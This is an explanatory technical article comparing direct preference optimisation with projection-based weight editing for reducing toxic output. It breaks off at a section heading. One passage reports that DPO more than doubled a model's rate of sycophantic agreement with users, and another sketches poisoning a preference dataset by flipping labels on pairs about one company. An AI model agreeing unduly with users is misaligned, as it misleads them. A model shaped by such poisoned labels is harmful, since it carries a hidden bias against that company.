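# Direct preference optimisation and post-hoc weight editing as ways to align a language model

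## Background: preferences, weights and two ways to change behaviour

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and post-hoc weight editing both change how a trained language model behaves. In DPO, a developer trains the model further by gradient descent on pairs of responses, with one response in each pair labelled as better. In weight editing, the developer calculates a change to the model's weights and applies it directly. Developers need such methods because a base model has only learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, so it reproduces the bad parts of that text along with the good.

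Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave the opening "You are such a piece of" to GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. The model ranked an expletive as the most likely next token and the harmless word "work" second, and went on to repeat the insult. Inoffensive prompts can also lead to toxic text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took about 100,000 sentence openings from web text and had several models continue each one 25 times. For 48% of the openings that an automatic classifier had rated non-toxic, the small version of GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation.

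A developer who wants to stop a model from producing abusive text can use preference training, which means collecting prompts with a civil and an abusive continuation for each and training the model to favour the civil one. Alternatively, the developer can edit the model by finding a pattern that abusive text shares in the model's internal vectors and removing that pattern from the weights. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, proposed an edit of this kind, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), and claimed that it amounts to a denoised version of a single DPO training step. Their claim connects theory about probabilities and preferences with theory about the geometry of weights, two areas that are otherwise largely separate.

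### The probability of a response

At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. Write x for the prompt, y for a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, and π for the model:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Over a few hundred tokens, the product becomes too small to handle, so in practice one adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). One very improbable token greatly lowers the probability of the whole response, however ordinary the rest of it is. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so a response can gain probability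 only if others lose it.

### From demonstrations to preferences

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a base model a behaviour. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and gradient descent (many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that most reduces the error) raises the log-probability of those responses. The method is limited by its data. Tone and tact are hard to convey by example, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to get people to compare two responses than to get experts to write a good one.

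A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Human labellers supply many such pairs, but software can make them too. Lee and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts, took GPT-2's ordinary continuation as the preferred response, and generated the rejected one with a technique that pushes the model towards toxic text. This gave them 24,576 pairs without anyone having to read and rank the responses.

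To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how they come about. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response winning depends on the two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the civil continuation has reward 2 and the abusive one reward 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a labeller should choose the civil continuation about 73 times in 100. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. The model is a simplification, because no assignment of rewards can reproduce the choices of labellers who on the whole prefer A to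 B, B to C and C to A.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the formula to work in two stages. First the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a probability for each token. Its training loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). At a difference of 1 the loss is 0.31; if the reward model has the two responses the wrong way round by the same amount, it is 1.31. Then the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to maximise

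average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it stood when this stage began. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities move apart. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each 50%. If training moves the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the favoured response has a reward one unit higher than the other, the shift also raises the average reward by 0.4. The penalty is β times the divergence, so the shift is a clear gain if β is 0.1 (a penalty of 0.037), a slight gain if β is 1 (0.37)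 and a loss if β is 2 (0.74). Real prompts have too many possible responses to sum over, so the trainer samples some from π and averages the log-ratio log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model would start producing text unlike that data. The language model might also converge on a single high-scoring answer instead of giving varied ones. PPO is cumbersome because it needs four networks, namely the reward model, the reference model, the model being trained and one that predicts future reward. DPO has the same penalised objective but trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

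### What the feed-forward blocks write

Weight editing requires some knowledge of the model's internals. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and each hidden state consists of 1,024 numbers. To represent a whole text as a single vector, researchers may average the hidden states of its tokens or use the last token's hidden state.

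Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens; the feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Neither replaces the hidden state h. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* as an information stream that the layers process and update, a view they credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with a fixed output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with larger dot products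 are more probable.

Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, by the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A block consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. The first matrix holds one key vector kᵢ for each neuron, the second one value vector vᵢ. A neuron compares the incoming hidden state with its key, and the strength of the match decides how much of its value vector it adds to the stream:

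MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

The number of neurons n is usually four times the length of the hidden state, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 in each layer, or 98,304 value vectors in all. The second matrix, with the value vectors as its columns, is the MLP value matrix. (Some papers write them as rows, which changes the notation and nothing else.)

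Keys respond to patterns in the text. In the 16-layer model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined, one key responded to phrases ending in a time range and another to passages about television shows. Value vectors make particular tokens more likely, and multiplying a value vector with the output vectors shows which ones. One in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Many value vectors have no obvious subject, though. When graduate students went through the 30 top tokens of each vector in a sample from GPT-2, they could assign about 37% of the tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

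The value matrix is an attractive target for editing because its vectors stay fixed after training, while the coefficients mᵢ that multiply them change with every input. Editing a value vector therefore changes the neuron's output wherever it fires.

### Directions, projection and the singular value decomposition

Editing methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts a person would recognise correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. The geometry is the same in 1,024 dimensions as in two, so this example uses two. Each hidden state is an arrow from the origin, and a direction is an arrow of length one, such as u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a hidden state onto u is the part of it that lies along u. For h = (2, 1), the product u · h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which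 is at right angles to u and so has no component in that direction. Doing the same to every hidden state moves them all onto the line through the origin perpendicular to u.

In matrix form, the projection onto u is P = uuᵀ, and multiplying a vector by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, removes its component along u. Several directions together span a subspace. For example, two directions span a plane if they do not lie on the same line. For k directions of length one at right angles to each other, the projection onto their subspace is P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₖuₖᵀ. Multiplying a value matrix by I − P removes the component of every value vector in that subspace.

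The singular value decomposition (SVD) can find directions worth removing. If a set of arrows forms the rows of a matrix T, the SVD factors T as UΣVᵀ, and the columns of V, called the right singular vectors, are directions in order of importance. The first is the direction along which the arrows have the largest sum of squared shadows. Each later one has the largest sum among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. For example, of the arrows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (1.6, −1.2) on the graph paper, the first two are long and lie along u, while the third is short and perpendicular to them. The SVD returns u first, with a singular value of about 11.2, and then (0.8, −0.6), with a singular value of 2. Keeping only the first direction loses little, and no other single direction would lose less. Likewise, in a larger matrix, no other choice of k directions loses less than the first k, which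 is why the SVD is a standard tool for separating a strong common pattern from scattered noise.

Some training methods also use low-dimensional structure. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so a common alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains an addition to it, BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For any input, the output of BA lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Uppaal and colleagues used LoRA at this rank to run DPO on models with six to seven billion weights. LoRA still learns its matrices through repeated gradient steps, whereas weight editing calculates the change directly.

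### Perplexity and toxicity scores

Anyone who alters a model to make it less abusive has to check that the abuse has gone down and that the model still works. For the second check, researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as though it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers commonly measure perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so a rise indicates damage to general fluency, but perplexity is a poor measure of how well the model answers questions.

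Toxicity scores come from a classifier. Gehman and colleagues used the Perspective API, which was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites and returns the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their own judgement on 100 web documents, but only 0.65 on 100 passages written by GPT-2, and these studies score text written by models. Such classifiers also rely heavily on swearwords and overrate the toxicity of text that is in African American English or mentions a minority identity. Relying on swearwords makes it easy to confuse profanity with abuse. For example, GPT-2 medium continued the word "Holy" with an expletive, followed by text about being glad to have got a certain book, which is profane but not abusive.

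A difference between two methods' scores is also meaningful only when one team has measured both in the same way. Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 21.7 on WikiText-2 for the unaltered GPT-2 medium, while Uppaal and colleagues report 29.7 for the same model and dataset. Both teams test toxicity with the hardest prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, but Lee and colleagues score the continuations with Perspective and Uppaal and colleagues use Detoxify, an open-source classifier.

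## What DPO optimises

The KL-penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to derive the reward from that solution, so DPO does not need a separate reward model.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Take a single prompt x and a reward function r. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

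where both sums run over all possible responses. Because r equals β · log exp(r/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β · Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with a high reward. It would be a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their total,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

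corrects this and gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective is β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change log Z(x). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* agree, so the optimum is π*.

Suppose again that the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and that one has a reward one unit higher. The optimal probability of the higher-reward response is 73% with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1.

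For real prompts nobody can evaluate this formula, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens alone. DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term, β · log Z(x), depends on the prompt and is the same for every response to it. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, so the term cancels:

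P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β · log [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

This expresses the labellers' choices through two language models, with no reward model. DPO puts the model in training, π, in the place of π* and makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(β · log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

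and the trainer averages it over the dataset. It is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with β times a log-ratio in the place of the reward. That quantity is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. Computing the loss takes two networks, the model and its frozen reference, and no text generation.

The substitution does not narrow the choice of rewards. Two reward functions that differ only by a term depending only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model, so they are interchangeable for this purpose. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of interchangeable rewards includes one that can be written as a log-ratio. They also derive a version of DPO for rankings of more than two responses.

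The loss penalises drift from the reference model through β rather than a separate penalty term. β sets how far the log-ratios have to move to account for the labels. If labellers choose one response 73% of the time, the rewards differ by 1, and the log-ratios must differ by 1/β. With β = 1, that difference is 1, which multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, it is 10, which multiplies them by about 22,000.

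### The gradient and its weight

Write m for the margin. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's own log-probabilities vary with the weights, and the gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Gradient descent moves the model's parameters against the gradient, which favours the preferred response over the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) weights each pair by the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response would win.

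If, partway through training with β = 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred response is 2 nats higher than under the reference model and that of the rejected response is 3 nats lower, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is then 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474 and the weight is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.378. At the start of training, the two models agreed, so the margin was 0 and the weight was 0.5. The pair therefore keeps about three quarters of its initial weight, even though the preferred response is now about seven times as likely and the rejected response about a twentieth as likely. If both changes had been in the opposite direction, the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622. The weight gets close to zero only at much larger margins. It is 0.007 at a margin of 5, which requires a gap of 50 nats at this β.

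Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly or only just gets right, including any with the wrong label. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

### DPO against PPO in 2023 and 2024

The original experiments covered three tasks, all with models that are small by today's standards. On film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 large (774 million weights) to continue the opening of a review with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so they knew the true reward and could measure how well each method optimised it. Across 22 training runs with different methods and penalty strengths, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence,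 even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores. DPO and PPO have the same objective here, so the gap reflects how well each method optimised it.

"Direct Preference Optimization" compares DPO with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

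People preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of about six percentage points on a sample of 272. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won 54% of the time when GPT-4 was also asked which summary was more concise and 47% when it was not. On the dialogue task, DPO on Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion weights) did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. This task provides little evidence about PPO, because the only PPO model available for comparison was no better than the base Pythia model.

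Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO had done badly in such comparisons because of how researchers ran it. On introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises, their standard PPO setup reduced Code Llama 34B's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. They then normalised the reward signal within batches, used much larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the trained one. With these changes PPO reached 44.4%. The tuned version also did better in dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred its responses to DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. (Both started from Llama 2 7B.)

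The gap was widest in programming. On CodeContests, a harder set, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the supervised model 15.2% and DPO none, because its output had decayed into meaningless snippets. But PPO training ran the model's own programs against test cases, while DPO used only a fixed collection of correct and incorrect programs. APPS gives a fairer comparison, since Xu and colleagues also trained DPO on the model's own programs, labelled using the same test cases. DPO still lowered the 34B model's score on introductory problems, to 34.2%. With the 7B model, however, plain supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher than PPO, at 30.0% against 29.4%.

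The two sets of experiments show that beating PPO is weak evidence that a method is better unless PPO was tuned properly, and that DPO on a fixed dataset is a poor choice when a program can check the answers. They do not establish a fixed ranking of DPO and PPO.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

According to the derivation, DPO and RLHF produce the same model, which is optimal given the labellers' preferences. This assumes that the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the data cover the relevant responses, and that the trained model can represent the optimum.

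When preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, RLHF has the same problem as DPO, because its reward model fits that formula to the same labels. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three, and the data contain equal numbers of each comparison. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, so both methods leave the model unchanged even though the labellers have clear preferences about every pair. The formula also fails when labellers never disagree. If everyone always chooses A over B, no finite difference in reward is large enough to fit the labels, and the margin can grow without limit.

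The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset, so it doesn't stop probability from moving to responses that nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain a single comparison, between the first two. A model that gives the three 80%, 10% and 10% has the same loss as one that gives them 8%, 1% and 91%, because the ratio between the first two is 8 to 1 in both cases.

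Xu and colleagues use an extreme case of this to prove that DPO has solutions that PPO cannot reach. Their reference model gives the third response zero probability, yet a model that produces it 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot reach this solution because the KL penalty for such a response is infinite. They also prove that every solution PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, so DPO shares any flaws of a reward model fitted to the same data. Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but a milder form of the problem occurs. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probability low because it samples responses from the model during training and applies the KL penalty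 to them.

The same weakness appeared in a larger test with SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers labelled for safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues started from a Llama 2 7B that had been fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, so the answers in the pairs were unlike its own. DPO raised the share of safe answers only from 41.6% to 55.4%. When they fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the dataset before running DPO, the share reached 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without that extra step.

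The closed-form optimum assumes that the trainer can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that the solution is exact only if one optimises over the whole space of policies. A language model has billions of weights but vastly more possible responses, so changing the weights to raise one response's probability also shifts the probabilities of many others.

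Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the model cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the model can express. Closeness is measured by an average over pairs of responses, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The outcome therefore depends on which comparisons the developer collected, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors.

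Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0 with one third each, so the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and the model cannot make both more likely at once. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A is better than C, so DPO raises θ to fit them, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. With β = 2 and only those comparisons, θ ends at 0.5. The probabilities are then 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average reward has fallen to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ, because it optimises the average reward over everything the model produces. DPO would also lower θ if most of the comparisons were between A and B.

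Poor coverage does not explain this result, because the reference model gives every response the same probability and the result holds even if the data include all three comparisons. It is less clear how much this matters for a real language model. The general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the model near its starting point, and the example has only one adjustable number, while a real model has billions. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes that would not alter RLHF's solution. After training with AuxDPO on a general preference dataset, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before either. This suggests that the correction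 is useful, but the experiments compare only variants of DPO and do not include RLHF.

The argument also gives RLHF an advantage by assuming that its reward model is accurate. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. If the reward model is also limited, either method can come out ahead, depending on which of the two models falls short and how. When both models have the same limitations, a form of DPO that gathers new pairs during training can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO. However, they also construct a case with a sparse reward that RLHF can recover from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs. DPO's equivalence to RLHF therefore assumes an ideal model and ideal data, and the size of the gap in practice has to be measured.

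### Where the pairs come from

One remedy for the coverage problem is to collect pairs that resemble what the model writes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy pairs as pairs of responses generated by the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Offline DPO uses a dataset fixed in advance, often with responses from other models. Online DPO generates new pairs throughout training, so it loses some of DPO's simplicity because it needs a reward model or another judge to label them. A compromise that takes less work is to generate one batch of responses from the model before training starts.

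Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, describe sampling both responses from the reference model and having people label which one they prefer. They expected developers to reuse public datasets in practice, and for that case they advised first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

Xu and colleagues tried an iterative version of DPO on SafeRLHF. In each round the current model wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and the newly trained model became the reference for the next round. The share of safe answers rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, which matches PPO. Helpfulness hardly improved, and after four rounds it was still far below PPO's (−2.96 against 1.69 on the dataset's own scale).

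Later work mostly favours on-policy pairs, with exceptions that depend on the task and the starting model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) supports them with theory and experiments. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy pairs raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but lowered it by 2.9 in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral 7B model with only basic supervised training learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5 72B than from its own. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been through full instruction tuning, learned more from their own responses. A plausible explanation is that a weak model's own responses contain too little worth preferring, while a capable model gains more from corrections to mistakes it makes.

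### DPO in current training pipelines

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has the most fully documented recent pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, in which the reward mostly comes from automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The DPO pairs are largely off-policy. Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, wrote the preferred response, and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. This produced 200,000 pairs for the version that reasons at length before answering. In most of these pairs, nobody judged the responses, and the label records only which model wrote each one.

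The contrast between the responses mattered more than the quality of the preferred one. Further supervised training on the Qwen3 32B responses reduced a 7B model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised the average to 72.9. This setup differs considerably from the one assumed in the derivation. The pairs are not sampled from Olmo, and the strong model's response is always preferred, so no finite reward difference fits the labels. Consistent with this, Ettinger and colleagues found that more data did not always help, and they tuned the dataset size.

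They also tested what DPO adds to reinforcement learning. In single runs with the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning alone averaged 70.1. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1. In the 32B model for ordinary chat, the two stages had different effects. On AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of chat responses, DPO raised the score from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, DPO raised the score from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 57.9. The safety score dropped from 92.1 to 88.9 after DPO and barely recovered after reinforcement learning.

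Other researchers have since found limits to this recipe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (undue agreement with the user) more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the strong-against-weak pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B underperformed when they replaced the responses in an existing preference dataset for a one-billion-weight model.

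DPO has no standard place in the training of other open models. *Ministral 3* (2026), *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) all describe online DPO, but at different points. *EngGPT2* (2026) follows supervised fine-tuning with a variant of DPO, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

| Training report | Place of DPO | Who writes the responses in the pairs |
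|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues (Olmo 3) | Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Mainly other models |
| *Ministral 3*, instruct models | After supervised fine-tuning, as the last stage | The model in training |
| *Ministral 3*, reasoning models | After reinforcement learning | The model in training |
| *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* | An additional alignment step | The model in training |
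| *Apertus 1.5*, 70B model | After reinforcement learning, offline and then online | A fixed dataset, then the model in training |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | None | No pairs |

Ministral 3 reports that online DPO was significantly better than offline DPO at matching human preferences. It was particularly useful against faults that the model produces, such as responses that never end. A fixed dataset of other models' responses is unlikely to contain such faults, so offline DPO has little chance to correct them. Phoenix-VL's trainers also replaced the yes-or-no label with the reward model's estimate of how likely each response is to win. If that estimate is 55%, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.2, whereas a yes-or-no label always favours a larger margin.

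Mellum 2's developers did not need preferences, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data. A program cannot check tone, helpfulness or the avoidance of abuse in the same way, so developers still need some form of comparison between responses to train for them.

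## Noisy preference data

DPO treats every label as a genuine judgement of which response is better. Both people and software mislabel some pairs, and the harm depends on how the errors arise.

### Four kinds of label noise

Random flips are the simplest kind of label noise. For example, a tired labeller might click on an abusive continuation when they meant to choose the civil one. The mistake is unrelated to the content of the pair, so another labeller would probably not repeat it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) adds the case of a tie, where the interface forces a choice between two equally good responses, so the label is arbitrary.

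Labellers can also disagree because they want different things. One may find an expletive in a friendly sentence harmless while another rejects it. Both labels are sincere, and their disagreement is noise only if the developer wants the model to learn just one of the two views. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that ordinary DPO assumes uniform preferences and so favours the majority. They describe variants that handle mixed preferences, including one that learns the different types of preference from the data and then minimises the largest regret of any group.

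Systematic bias affects many labels in the same direction. A common example is a preference for longer answers regardless of content. Software has biases too. A toxicity classifier that relies on swearwords will always reject friendly responses that contain them, so running it again does not help.

In deliberate poisoning, someone mislabels pairs to change what the model learns. For example, a contributor to a public dataset might reverse the label on every pair that mentions a certain company and leave the rest unchanged.

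### How often labellers disagree

In the human comparison of DPO's and PPO's Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found that two people chose the same summary 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If each person independently picks the summary most people prefer with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 65% then gives a q of about 0.77, which means about 23% of individual labels go against the majority preference. This estimate comes from a hard comparison, between two systems trained for the same task, and it doesn't separate careless mistakes from differences in taste.

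Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues, is often used to study label noise. It has only one label per pair, so the evidence about its noise is indirect. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small models on 30% of the human labels and tested them on the rest. A model with 125 million weights matched the human label on 63.8% of pairs, and one with 500 million weights on 63.2%. Both noisy labels and the models' small size would limit these scores. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, tried a noise-corrected loss on the same dataset with assumed flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% worked best. This suggests some noise but does not measure it, because the assumed rate also changes the size of the training updates.

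### How flips change the gradient and the optimum

Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the pair. At the first step every pair has a weight of 0.5. Let g be ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x), where y_w is the response that is truly better. A correct label contributes −0.5βg to the gradient and a flipped label contributes +0.5βg. The expected gradient is

(1 − ε) · (−0.5βg) + ε · (0.5βg) = −0.5β · (1 − 2ε) · g

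Flips at a rate of 20% therefore leave 60% of the signal, and flips at 40% leave 20%. At 50% there is no signal, because the labels are no better than coin tosses. (A projection edit does not depend on the sign of the difference between two texts, so flips hardly affect it.)

Flipped labels shrink the average gradient but not the random variation between batches. Raising the learning rate can make up for the smaller gradient, but it also amplifies the variation. Restoring the original ratio of signal to variation takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

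The effect at the end of training is different. If labellers truly prefer y_w with probability p, the labels show it winning with probability

p̃ = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

The DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the observed preference rate p̃, so the optimal margin m is the log-odds log [p̃ / (1 − p̃)]. With a true preference rate of 90% and 20% of labels flipped, the observed rate is 74%, and the optimal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At β = 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios shrinks from 22 nats to about 10.5.

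Label flips don't change the order of the responses as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, but they reduce the margins of strong preferences proportionally more than those of weak ones. With 20% flips, a true preference rate of 60% keeps about 60% of its margin, while a true rate of 99% keeps only 29%. At the same flip rate, a unanimous preference has a target margin of 1.39, whereas clean labels would set no finite target.

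This calculation assumes that the flips are independent of the content, that the model can set each margin without disturbing the others, and that training runs to convergence on enough labels for each pair to reveal p̃. In practice, most pairs have a single label, so the observed rate is 0% or 100%, and a model with billions of weights can memorise the label even if it is wrong.

### Mislabelled pairs late in training

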